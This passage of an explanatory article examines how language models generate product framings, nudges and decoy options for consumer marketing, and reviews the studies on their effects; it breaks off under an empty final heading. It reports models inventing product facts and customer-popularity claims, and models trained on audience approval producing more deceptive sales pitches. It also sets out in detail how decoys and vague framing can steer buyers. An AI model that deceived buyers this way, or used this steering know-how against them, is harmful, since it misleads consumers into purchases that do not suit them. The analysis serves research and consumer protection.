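# Nudges and decoy options designed by language models in consumer marketing

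## What choice architecture is and what language models add

Choice architecture is the way someone offering a choice selects, orders, describes and displays the options. A grocer does this when deciding what to put at eye level, and a web shop when deciding which product to list first. Sellers can now hand much of this work to a language model, a program that writes text and computer code on request. The model can write product descriptions, suggest which plans to show side by side, build the page and chat with customers.

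A newspaper's subscription page might offer three monthly plans: digital access for $6, the printed paper for $12, and print plus digital, also for $12. The print-only plan is pointless because readers can get both for the same price. The third plan is already selected when the page opens, and the line "about 40 cents a day" appears under its price. The Economist once sold subscriptions with a similarly pointless option, and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely used the offer in a study. *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie* (2019), a Polish article on the subject, reproduces his two versions, one with the pointless option and one without.

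In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) use the term choice architect for the person who creates the setting in which others decide. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts choices without removing options or changing their cost much. On the newspaper's page, moving the tick from the third plan to the first would be a nudge. Thaler and colleagues wanted nudges to help people choose better by their own standards. A seller can use the same devices for steering, which means moving buyers toward an option because it serves the seller.

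The tick marks the default, the option that applies if the buyer does nothing. The line about 40 cents is framing, the seller's choice of how to word or emphasize the same facts. Here, 40 cents a day and $12 a month are the same price. The print-only plan is a decoy, a third option the seller adds to make another one look better. The option the seller wants people to take (here print plus digital) is the target, and its rival (digital alone) is the competitor.

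In *Beyond nudges*, Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) divide the tools of choice architecture into those that structure the choice, such as defaults and the number of options, and those that describe the options. They also argue that no choice architecture is neutral. A page that lists plans has to put one of them first, and if none is preselected, the default is to buy nothing.

### The attraction effect

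The print-only plan can raise sales of the combined plan even though hardly anyone buys it. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed this effect with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had just two listed attributes, which for beer were the price of a six-pack and a quality rating out of 100 from a blind taste test.

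One of Huber and colleagues' beer sets began with two options, a target and a competitor. The target cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70, so the choice depended on how much the buyer cared about quality. The decoy also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40. A buyer who prefers good beer and low prices has no reason to choose it over the target, but it is still cheaper than the competitor. Huber and colleagues called such an option asymmetrically dominated, meaning that it is worse than the target on at least one attribute and better on none, but better than the competitor on at least one.

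Most models of choice at the time assumed regularity, which means that adding an option can never make people more likely to pick one that was already there. In symbols, if an option *x* belongs to a set *A*, and *A* is part of a larger set *B*, then Pr(*x*; *A*) ≥ Pr(*x*; *B*). This ruled out the possibility that adding a decoy could make people more likely to choose the target. Marketers also believed that a new product takes most of its customers from the products it resembles. Since the decoy usually resembles the target most, it should have drawn more customers from the target than from any other option.

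Instead, the target's share rose by 9.2 percentage points on average (a rise from 20% to 25% is 5 percentage points). This rise is called the attraction effect, or decoy effect. It ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time. When 93 of them chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was much smaller, with the target's share at 53%, compared with 56% with the decoys. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

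The effect also depended on the decoy's position. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute but were worse on its weak one, like the beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40, added 13 points. A beer with the target's quality and a price of $2.20, between the two rivals' prices, belonged to a group of decoys that added only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that the decoy widens the range of quality. With a 40-rated beer on the list, quality spans 30 points instead of 20, so the competitor's 20-point lead may look smaller. If so, a beer rated 30 should work even better, but decoys of that more extreme kind added the same 13 points. Another explanation is that the target is easier to compare with the decoy than either is with the competitor, so a buyer who wants to save effort may make only the easy comparison and choose the better of the two. The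 experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The task was also very simple, as the students read two numbers per option and ticked a box. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to be harder to spot among more options with more attributes. The 9 points are therefore a poor forecast of the effect in a real shop, and later researchers have questioned how far the effect applies to real products.

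### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

The newspaper could promote its combined plan in four ways that differ a good deal morally. Informing means giving buyers the facts they need. One version of the page lists the prices, the contents of each plan and the renewal date. Persuading means giving reasons that buyers can weigh and reject. A second version adds that the combined plan suits people who read the weekend edition on paper and the weekday news on a phone. Deceiving means producing a false belief. A third version shows a countdown clock for an offer that will still be available tomorrow. Manipulating, roughly, means influencing people by neither reasons nor force. A fourth version states only true facts, but the button for declining reads "No, I don't care what happens in the world".

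Philosophers have not agreed on a precise definition of manipulation. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) locates it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that it still lacks a broad theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those about bypassing reason, those about trickery and those about pressure. An influential account in the first group, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits framing well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with "90% survival" than the same one with "10% fatality", and few would notice why. But buyers can see what the newspaper's guilt-inducing button is for, so the definition fits that case badly, and a reviewer who looks only for hidden influence will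 miss such open pressure.

Sellers can argue that no choice architecture is neutral, and that since some plan must come first, it may as well be the profitable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with an analogy. A passenger in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Whether a decoy with an honest price is more like the bump or the shove remains in dispute.

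### Deceptive design

Regulators and designers mostly use a more practical term, deceptive design (also called a dark pattern), for an interface that misleads or pressures users against their interests. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) adds that a design counts as deceptive if it impairs people's ability to make a free and informed choice, whatever the designer intended. The paper merges ten academic and regulatory lists, which together held 245 entries with many overlapping names, into five broad strategies with more specific patterns under each.

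The table pairs the five strategies with shop examples from *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote all the example components.

| Strategy | How it works | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Favours certain actions through layout, emphasis or preselection | A membership form collects names and email addresses without explaining what the shop will do with them |
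| Forced action | Makes users do something extra before they can go on | A sign-up window opens after the customer fills the cart, and it has no close button |
| Social engineering | Plays on social pressure or common biases | A cancellation page dwells on the benefits the member would lose |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays important information | A product list shows high ratings but not how many reviews they rest on |
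| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A shopping cart has no control for removing an item |

Older papers may list a slightly different set of five strategies. In 2018, Gray and colleagues listed nagging as a separate strategy; they now classify it under forced action and have added social engineering. Researchers also use the strategies outside retail, and *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) applies them to the screens in cars.

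The line between a nudge and a deceptive design is unclear. Gray and colleagues include preselecting a more expensive product among their patterns, under interface interference, so the newspaper's tick is suspect. *Online Choice Architecture*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is broader and covers the whole environment in which people act online, including the placement of choices and the design of interfaces. Its list of 21 practices, which also appears in a document on the OECD's website, includes defaults, framing, and "choice overload and decoys". The CMA flags the last of these as usually or always harmful but does not flag defaults or framing, presumably because so much depends on how a seller uses them.

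According to Johnson and colleagues, a default respects buyers' freedom if they know it may be a recommendation or a sales tactic and can easily change it, but not if it works because they never realised they had a choice or because changing it is too much trouble. They say it is often prudent to preselect the option most people pick when they have to choose for themselves and have time to do so. The newspaper could find out which option that is by showing some visitors a page with nothing preselected.

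### What language models change

A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to an input, called the prompt. A business that deploys a model can also give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that apply to every exchange and that customers usually do not see. Chen and colleagues used both. The ordinary prompt asked for a piece of a web shop, such as a search panel or a cancellation page. In one condition, the system prompt listed nine business goals, such as maximising sales and minimising abandoned carts, none of which mentioned deception or any particular design.

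Sellers used every device described so far long before language models existed. The most obvious change is that trying out variations now takes less effort. In 1982 Huber and colleagues suggested that a firm could test decoys by altering a sample of its printed catalogues and mailing them. A model can write a hundred versions of a page in an afternoon, and the seller can show each to some of the site's visitors. The seller can also screen the versions first on simulated consumers, which are language models that answer as a described buyer would. Checking the output has not become easier at the same rate. Chen and colleagues had four models generate 1,080 shop components, and four interaction designers then had to label every one by hand.

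Tailoring to the individual also predates language models. Johnson and colleagues described websites that set the language by the visitor's country and defaults that adapt to a customer's past behaviour. Those systems pick from settings that someone prepared in advance, whereas a model can write a new pitch for each visitor. It can present the combined plan as a bargain to a student and as a comfortable habit to a pensioner, with the same price and contents. This makes a consumer authority's work harder, since a screenshot of what one person saw no longer shows what the shop tells everybody else.

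A shopper who asks a language model for a good cordless drill may see no page of products. A retailer fills a shelf from known stock, and a conventional recommender system ranks items from an inventory, but a language model can compose its shortlist on the spot, and the shopper may never consider a brand it leaves out. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) call language models "emergent choice architects". They asked six models for recommendations in five product categories, with web search switched off. The same question could bring back different brands in a different order, and stating a need or a constraint changed which brands came up. They therefore measure a brand's presence as the share of many repeated answers in which it appears.

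In that experiment, nobody had chosen the brands on the list. But a shop that runs its own assistant writes the system prompt and can tell the model which products to favour.

The last change is in who does the designing. Placing a decoy used to require knowledge of the research, and even specialists in 1982 got 13 points from one placement and 4 from another. But the principle is simple enough to automate. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) filled a handful of text templates with prices and quality ratings to produce more than 5,000 decoy questions, which they used to test whether decoys influence language models' own choices. Models also write working web pages for people with little coding experience. A shop owner who has never heard of defaults or decoys may ask for a checkout page that sells more and get one with the most expensive plan preselected. Under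 Gray and colleagues' definition, that page is deceptive design if it distorts the buyer's choice, whether or not the owner intended it to.

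## How models generate product framings and what the trials show

The simplest way to get a product framing from a language model is to ask for a few and pick the one that reads best. A more ambitious seller runs a loop in which the model writes several wordings, some method scores them, and the model uses the scores to write better ones. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues built such a loop for advertising slogans in *Information Design with Large Language Models* (2025).

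### From product facts to finished wording

The model first receives product facts, a business goal and a description of the buyer. In the case study by Dütting and colleagues, the product was a new outerwear line from a fictional brand with a following among hikers. The goal was to sell it, preferably at full price, and the buyers were style-conscious people who like the idea of performance clothing. Search advertisers can also give the model keywords. In *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel (2026) take these from the top search results and from the page the ad links to.

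Each input can spoil the result. Product facts are often thin, and a model that has to write an attractive paragraph from three facts may invent others. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, used a model to turn Amazon listings for instant coffee into structured facts. The model marked whether each value was stated in the listing or guessed (for example, a dark roast from the words "French roast"), and the researchers then checked everything by hand. A shop with 50,000 products probably won't check them all. If the business goal mentions only sales, nothing in the loop penalizes a misleading sentence. The described buyer may also look nothing like the shop's customers. For example, the simulated consumers in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) included a girl from Kansas on her way to see the Wizard of Oz.

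The model then writes candidate texts. Halimeh and colleagues asked for exactly two sentences and at most 50 words per text. Their model tended to open every text the same way, so they showed it its earlier texts and told it not to reuse the phrasing. Six texts still reached participants with stray lines in them, such as an announcement that a new explanation was about to follow. An invented fact is worse than a stray line because it reads as smoothly as a true one. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a basketball shoe whose slogan celebrates a partnership with a team that doesn't exist.

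Writing text while the customer waits is often too slow. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a system for search ads on Douyin, a Chinese video app, that writes personalised titles in advance and picks a stored one when someone searches. The system goes through all active campaigns about every five hours. This helps a consumer authority, which can ask a seller with this kind of system for its stored wordings.

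Scores come from simulated consumers or from live sales data. In the slogan loop, a model reads each slogan and estimates the probabilities the target buyer would then assign to four types of clothes (chic or functional, durable or not). Ordinary optimisation software then calculates how much the seller could earn from a buyer with those beliefs. For one real slogan and product description, GPT-5.2's estimates came close to the pooled judgement of 55 people. But simulated consumers may prefer text that resembles their own style, as El and Zou warn. Live data avoids this problem, but shops mostly record clicks and purchases, so a wording that leads to many returns can still score highest. And if a shop tries a hundred wordings on a few hundred visitors each, some will score well by luck and do worse afterwards.

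Next, the scores go back to the model. Dütting and colleagues also included the reasons for each score and a note on what had changed since the previous version. They ran the loop with two models, both starting from text that Patagonia uses for its outerwear. Claude Sonnet 4 made bold changes and reached a higher score than GPT-5.2, which made only light edits. Both beat the original, but only in the simulation and with an audience that Patagonia may not be trying to reach. This step is risky because the loop favors whatever the scoring method overrates. If the simulated consumers are too easily impressed by words like "premium", the model will overuse those words within a few rounds.

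The last step is a check for false claims. In the slogan loop, another model gives each wording a soundness score between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies it by the expected profit. A high profit score can therefore make up for inaccuracy. For example, a slogan with a profit score of 0.9 and a soundness score of 0.8 gets 0.72, which beats a fully accurate slogan with a profit score of 0.7. A seller who cares about accuracy should instead reject any slogan below a minimum soundness score, whatever its expected profit.

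### A starting belief and a selective recommendation

Dütting and colleagues also model mathematically how framing can help a seller. Their model extends Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic theory in which a seller who knows more than the buyer decides in advance when to recommend a product. The buyer knows this policy and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. The extended model adds framing, which sets the buyer's initial belief before she receives a recommendation. The framing is the same for every product, like a brand's slogan, while the recommendation depends on the product.

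Suppose a shop has 100 products and 30 of them suit a certain buyer. She can't tell which, and she buys a product if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to suit her. Without recommendations she buys nothing, because 30% is too low. If the seller recommended only the 30 suitable products, she would buy those. But the seller can sell more by adding 30 unsuitable ones to the list. Each recommended product then has a 30 in 60 chance of suiting her, just enough for her to buy all 60. Her 50% estimate is correct, since half of what she buys does suit her.

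Now a slogan raises her starting belief that a product is suitable to 40%, although the true share is still 30%. The seller recommends every suitable product and two thirds of the unsuitable ones. Out of 100 products, she expects the seller to recommend 40 suitable ones and 40 of the 60 unsuitable ones, so she still thinks a recommended product has a 50% chance of being suitable. The seller actually recommends 30 suitable products and about 47 of the 70 unsuitable ones.

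| Out of 100 products | Starting belief 30% (correct) | Starting belief 40% (framed) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and recommended | 30 | 30 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 30 | 47 |
| Total recommended and bought | 60 | 77 |
| Share of purchases that suit the buyer | 50% | 39% |
| Share she believes will suit her | 50% | 50% |

In general, let *p* be the true share of suitable products and *f* the buyer's belief about that share after framing, with *f* no higher than 50%. The seller can recommend a fraction *f*/(1 − *f*) of the unsuitable products, so total sales are *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/(1 − *f*). If the slogan brings her belief to 50%, the seller can recommend every product.

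All 17 extra purchases are products that don't suit her. Yet the seller need not have made any false statements about the products, since the slogan can be vague and a recommendation is hard to call true or false. A reviewer who checks the shop's text line by line would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would see the problem only by comparing what buyers expect from recommended products with how many buyers end up satisfied.

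Framing does nothing for sales here unless the recommendations change too. With the old list of 60 and the new slogan, she would feel surer about each product (61% instead of 50%) but buy the same 60. If her starting belief were slightly lower, at 29%, a product on the old list would look slightly less than 50% likely to suit her, and sales would drop from 60 to zero. Dütting and colleagues prove that jumps like this are typical when the recommendation policy is fixed, and that finding the best framing for a fixed policy is computationally hard in general. If the seller adjusts framing and recommendations together, the best achievable profit changes smoothly and the search is more manageable. A seller who isn't sure how well the slogan works can then leave a margin by planning for a belief of 38% instead of 40%, which loses only about 4 of the 77 sales.

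The buyer in the model knows exactly how often the shop recommends things that don't suit her, but she never notices that its slogan has misled her. A regular customer who is disappointed by six purchases in ten would presumably notice, so the example fits new customers and one-off purchases best.

### Recommended coffees and hotels

The best controlled evidence on generated framing comes from Halimeh and colleagues, who ran two online studies with 529 people in total, one on instant coffee and one on hotels in Vienna. Participants stated and ranked their preferences, then saw four products that matched those preferences about equally well. They picked the one they would consider buying or booking. Two of the four had an environmental attribute, such as recyclable coffee packaging or a hotel's Green Key certificate. The products had invented brand names and no prices or ratings.

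Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short explanation for each product, and each participant saw one of four versions at random. The baseline version mentioned only how the product matched the person's preferences. A plain version added that the site recommended the hotel for its Green Key certificate. The framing version said the certificate meant that the hotel reduces environmental harm and helps preserve the planet for later generations. The social norm version described what other people do, saying that many guests booking in the area had chosen the hotel for its certificate.

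| Explanation | Chose a greener product | Odds compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only (baseline) | 51% | 1 |
| Plain statement | 54% | 1.08 (not significant) |
| Framing | 69% | 2.39 |
| Social norm | 67% | 1.89 |

Half the products were greener, so the 51% baseline is about what chance would produce, and the plain statement hardly changed it. Framing and the social norm roughly doubled the odds of choosing a greener product. Odds are the number of people who choose something divided by the number who don't, so doubling them less than doubles the share who choose it. With framing, the odds rose from about 1 to 1 to 2.2 to 1, which raised the share by 18 percentage points. The odds in the table are also adjusted for age, environmental values and other differences between participants. Results were similar for coffee and hotels, even though people usually think harder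 about choosing a hotel.

Participants rated the explanations with a plain environmental statement as more useful than the baseline ones, but chose no differently. A seller or reviewer who tests wordings by asking for people's opinions could therefore pick one that doesn't affect choices. With framing, participants also found the choice easier, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the wording helped them choose between products they had little other reason to prefer, since all four were equally good matches and none had a price. A hotel that costs €40 more per night would be a harder test, and nobody in these studies spent any money.

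In a pilot, text alone had much weaker effects, so Halimeh and colleagues put a green badge on the two greener products in every version except the baseline. The fairest way to measure the effect of the wording is therefore to compare it with the plain version, which also had the badge. In that comparison, framing added 15 points and the social norm added 13.

Their check for false claims covered only statements about the product's environmental attribute. GPT-5.2 rated 99.2% of these statements as supported by the verified attribute, and two people who rechecked a sample agreed almost every time. The few failures were overstatements, such as packaging that "will be recycled" where the facts said only that it could be. The social-norm texts also included unchecked claims about other customers, for example that they had widely chosen a coffee for its recyclable packaging. The prompt told the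 model to report what similar customers "actually did" but gave it only the participant's preferences and the product's attributes, so the model had to make up the claims about popularity. An honest shop could therefore send the kind of message that produced the 67% result only if its sales records supported it.

### Weekly messages in Beijing dormitories

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, measured what people did over five weeks instead of what they said they would choose. They enrolled 233 students in university dormitories in Beijing, at most one per room, and recorded electricity and hot-water use for four weeks before the first message. A chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each student a weekly report comparing their recent use with that of similar students. One group got the report as text and another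 as an image. The third got the image plus a section in which a language model wrote personal suggestions, described an everyday situation in which to follow them, and explained the likely savings in familiar terms.

The model based its suggestions on each student's profile, recent use and earlier exchanges with the chatbot, and on a library of advice drawn from 3,219 public documents. A researcher checked every personalised suggestion for safety before it was sent and objected to none. A shop with a million customers could not feasibly repeat this check, which covered only 78 students.

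Students who received personalised messages used 32.4% less electricity than in the baseline period, compared with reductions of 14.1% for the text report and 16.0% for the image report. The gap of 18.3 points between the personalised and text groups was equivalent to 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day (*p* = 0.014, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the messages made no difference). It reached full size by the second week and lasted to the end. The results for hot water were less clear. The personalised group saved 14.1% and the text group 4.3%, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.087), and the image group saved nearly as much as the personalised group, at 11.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the hot water results were weaker because a shorter shower is less pleasant, while switching off a light causes no discomfort.

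The analyses include fewer students than the headline number, 169 for electricity and 166 for hot water, because the rest had too many missing or implausible readings. The students also submitted their own readings, though a weekly cross-check flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity figures it could compare. A bigger problem in applying the result to marketing is that the messages both reworded facts and gave students advice the other groups didn't get, so the trial can't separate the effect of the framing from that of the advice.

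Serving one student for five weeks also cost about $8 in model fees but saved only about $2 in electricity and water. Model prices have fallen since, and a seller would compare the cost with its profit on a sale, which can be far more than $8 for a phone contract or a holiday.

An earlier survey experiment by much the same team gives another reason not to rely on people's opinions of a message. In *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed 1,515 students examples of such messages and asked about their intentions to save water and energy. Intentions averaged 3.63 on a five-point scale with no message, 3.79 with usage statistics and 3.93 with a model's suggestions added. Yet the students who saw the suggestions ranked them as the least important part of the message.

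The coffee and hotel studies and the Beijing trial all served environmental aims, which many participants probably shared. The students in Beijing had even signed up to report their consumption every day. A shop that steers people toward its most profitable plan can't count on customers sharing its aim, and some would object if they understood what it was doing. Neither project tested whether generated wording works as well in that case. Halimeh and colleagues warn that the same techniques could covertly steer users toward aims that don't serve them.

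### Advertising text and real buyers

Sellers have also tested generated text on real customers, but few of the published trials measure sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a paper on seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform, described the causal evidence on sales as limited.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu tracked purchases in three randomised trials, run over a year with the wine retailer Wine Access, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work. Each two-week trial compared marketing emails by an AI system with emails by the company's own writers, using a pool of 27,500 subscribers. In one pair of emails, for a Syrah, both versions raised purchases, and the AI version cost a fraction as much. Dubé and Xu concluded that the company could shrink its writing team. For a seller, this saving may be a better reason to use a model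 than any extra persuasive power.

Facebook ran a much larger trial on clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two models that suggest ad text to advertisers. One was trained to imitate good ads, and the other was trained further, with higher scores for text that resembled text that had drawn clicks. For ten weeks in early 2024, about 35,000 advertisers were randomly assigned one of the models, and they produced about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate (clicks per display) was 6.7% higher with the second model in relative terms, so an ad that had drawn 30 clicks per 1,000 displays would draw about 32. The result shows what market feedback adds to a model that already writes ads, but not how either model compares with a human copywriter.

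Ads can also get more clicks without being more persuasive. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 search keywords in which a model wrote ad text for each keyword and the control group used templates. The search engine displayed the generated ads 8% more often on phones and 12% more often on desktop computers, and total clicks rose, but the click-through rate stayed about the same. The extra clicks seem to have come from the search engine's ranking system favouring the style of the generated text, not from readers finding it more persuasive.

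Experiments that ask people which ad they prefer give larger numbers. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 400 people compared ads for particular personality types and split almost evenly, with 51.1% for the model's ads and 48.9% for those by human experts. In a second study, 800 people compared ads built on general principles of persuasion, and the model's ads won 59.1% of the time. Those principles included scarcity and consensus, the idea that other people are buying. Both are easy to invent, as the coffee study showed. Ratings also didn't match behaviour in that study, so the 59.1% is weak evidence about sales.

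### Training on an audience's reactions

Purchases and clicks don't show whether the text that prompted them was true. To check this directly, El and Zou trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to win over an audience, and counted false or misleading claims before and after training. They did this for sales, election speeches and social media posts.

In the sales task, a model received an Amazon description of an electronic product and instructions to write a one-paragraph pitch that encouraged purchases while staying true to the description. It wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products, and 20 consumers simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained one version of the model to reproduce the pitch that most of the consumers had chosen, and another to predict the consumers' comments as well. The trained models competed against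 their untrained versions on another 1,024 products, and GPT-4o judged whether each pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

The best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The detailed figures are less tidy.

| Model and training | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
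| Llama, chosen pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, chosen pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 6.3% sales gain is the first row's winning margin over an even split. It measures how often simulated consumers preferred one pitch to another, not actual sales. The 14.0% comes from the second row, which used the other training method. It is a relative rise in the share of pitches flagged, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or roughly three more pitches in a thousand. This result is also fragile, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those runs flagged exactly the same share before and after training.

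A second version of the experiment provides stronger evidence. It described the simulated consumers only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area, instead of giving each a life story. After training on pitches and comments, Llama's share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three checks after training found a higher share than any check before it. Llama also won 57.1% of its contests.

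Qwen's results in the table don't fit well with the idea, suggested by the word "bargain", that the models gained sales by deceiving. Its deceptive pitches rose by more than half in one case, but it won almost no extra contests. Perhaps training on winning pitches makes a model write more like a salesperson, and overclaiming comes with the style. In an example from El and Zou, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention any material. After training on chosen pitches, the model wrote of "high-quality materials", and after training on comments too, it wrote that the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which the product description doesn't mention.

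El and Zou also tested whether real people share the simulated consumers' preferences. They showed people recruited online pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The answers came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.00016 implies. Still, this is decent evidence that training on simulated consumers can produce text that people like better. It doesn't show that they liked the false claims, because the test didn't separate accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

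Real markets differ from the simulation in ways that could push the result in either direction. The simulated consumers saw only two paragraphs. Real buyers can read reviews, return a watch case that isn't silicone and avoid the seller next time, and El and Zou accept that this might punish invented facts and reduce the problem. It would work less well for claims that buyers can't easily check, such as how long a battery will last in three years. Sellers also have to protect their reputations and obey the law, and the training included neither constraint. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for sales can make it less accurate even when its instructions demand accuracy, but how often this happens in actual shops is unknown.

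Even before it was trained to sell, and when explicitly told to stick to the product description, Llama wrote pitches that GPT-4o judged deceptive about 2% of the time. At that rate, a catalogue of a million products would have more than 20,000 listings judged deceptive. Larger and newer models may well do better, but a seller would have to test them to know.

A seller who wants to train a model like this faces few obstacles. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. When El and Zou tried the same training through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task.

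## Decoy options designed by a language model

A seller can also ask a language model what to offer next to the product it wants people to buy. Suppose a phone company has plan A, with 50 GB of data for €10 a month, and plan B, with 100 GB for €16. The company would rather sell B, and the model suggests adding plan D, with 90 GB for €17. D costs more than B and includes less data, so a buyer who compares all three plans has no reason to take it. D is called asymmetrically dominated because only B dominates it; D still has more data than A.

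Finding a decoy D is easy, since a short script could list every combination of price and data that is worse than B on both counts but not worse than A on both. It is harder to know how many buyers D would move from A to B, and whether a language model can predict that number.

### What a decoy could earn

Economists often describe choices like this with the logit model. It gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive buyers find it on average, and turns the utilities into shares:

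P(*i*; *S*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ)

Here *S* is the set of plans on offer, *u*ᵢ is the utility of plan *i*, and the sum runs over every plan *j* in *S*. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set A's utility to 0. If B has a utility of −0.4, then exp(−0.4) is 0.67 and B's share is 0.67/1.67, or 40%. If the company then adds D, which almost nobody likes, with a utility of −3, the denominator grows by 0.05 and B's share falls to 39%.

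The formula needs an extra term to produce an attraction effect. If seeing D makes B look better and adds 0.5 to B's utility, that utility becomes 0.1 and B's share rises to 1.11/2.15, or 51%.

| | Without D | With D, no change in B's appeal | With D, B's utility up by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Plan B | 40% | 39% | 51% |
| Plan D | – | 3% | 2% |
| Revenue per buyer | €12.41 | €12.54 | €13.24 |

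Revenue rises by 13 cents even in the middle column, where D has taken customers from B, because a few people buy D itself at €17. In the logit model, adding any plan priced above the current average revenue raises revenue. A company that earns more after adding a third plan therefore can't conclude that the decoy worked, and should check whether B's share went up.

In the last column, 11 more of every 100 buyers take B, and they pay €6 more a month than they would have paid for A. Some of them will use the extra data. The two buyers who take D pay €1 more than B costs and get 10 GB less.

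The 0.5 is only an assumption. It raises B's share by 11 points, close to the 9 points Huber and colleagues found among students in 1982.

### Why ordinary models rule the effect out

Without the extra term, the logit model cannot produce the last column for any choice of utilities. The ratio of B's share to A's would be exp(*u*_B − *u*_A), which is 0.67 here regardless of the other options listed, so D would take buyers from A and B in proportion to their shares.

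More flexible models drop this restriction but still can't produce the effect. In a random utility model, each buyer assigns every plan a value, which can vary between people and from day to day, and picks the plan with the highest value. A buyer who values A at 7 and B at 6 picks A. If the company adds D, she might switch to D but not to B, because she still values A more than B. No other buyer can switch to B either, so B's share can fall or stay the same but not rise. This limit is the regularity condition that Huber and colleagues' students violated. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) point out in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* that the attraction effect is incompatible with any random utility model.

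Software that uses such a model to decide which products a seller should list will treat D as a slightly unpopular product and miss any effect it has on B. *Assortment optimization under the perception-adjusted Luce model* (2026) describes growing interest in models that go beyond random utility, and works out the most profitable product lists under one of them. Even with a better model, the seller still needs data on how people choose, or a substitute for such data, to find out whether the comparison with D is worth 0.5, 0.05 or nothing.

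### Decoys for air travellers

Only one study has directly tested decoys designed with the help of language models. In *Large Language Models Enable Personalized Nudges to Promote Carbon Offsetting*, Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get more air passengers to pay for offsets, which fund projects meant to compensate for a flight's emissions. Tailoring a decoy to different kinds of passenger would normally require a large dataset of past choices. Instead, they had language models emulate travellers' decisions and used the results to choose a decoy for each traveller profile. They then surveyed 3,495 people in China, Germany, India, Singapore and the United States, and compared the tailored decoys with a uniform setting that ignored the profiles.

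Tailoring raised offsetting by 3 to 7%, and most of the gain came from travellers who had little trust in offset programmes. The abstract of the first version, from August 2025, gives only the overall range, so a seller can't assume that tailoring worked equally well in all five countries.

The abstract doesn't specify whether the 3 to 7% is a rise in percentage points or a relative rise. If 20% of travellers would buy an offset anyway, a rise of 5 points takes the share to 25%, but a relative rise of 5% takes it only to 21%. The abstract also mentions no real payments, and people may well agree to an offset in a survey that they would skip at an airline's checkout. Maksimenko and colleagues estimate that tailoring would avoid another 2.3 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, but they extrapolate this figure from survey answers to a whole industry.

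The comparison also measures only what tailoring adds. To measure the effect of the decoy itself, a seller would need a third group that sees no decoy.

There is no comparable test for ordinary retail goods such as phone plans, coffee or headphones. The Beijing trial by Li and colleagues measured real behaviour and used messages tailored by a model, but it had no decoys. Offsets are also an unusual product, because they give the buyer nothing to use and many travellers have probably never considered what they would pay for one. Phone customers usually have some idea of how much data they need. Since firm preferences weaken the attraction effect, tailored decoys may well influence choices of phone plans less than they influenced choices of offsets.

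### Flights and supermarket wine

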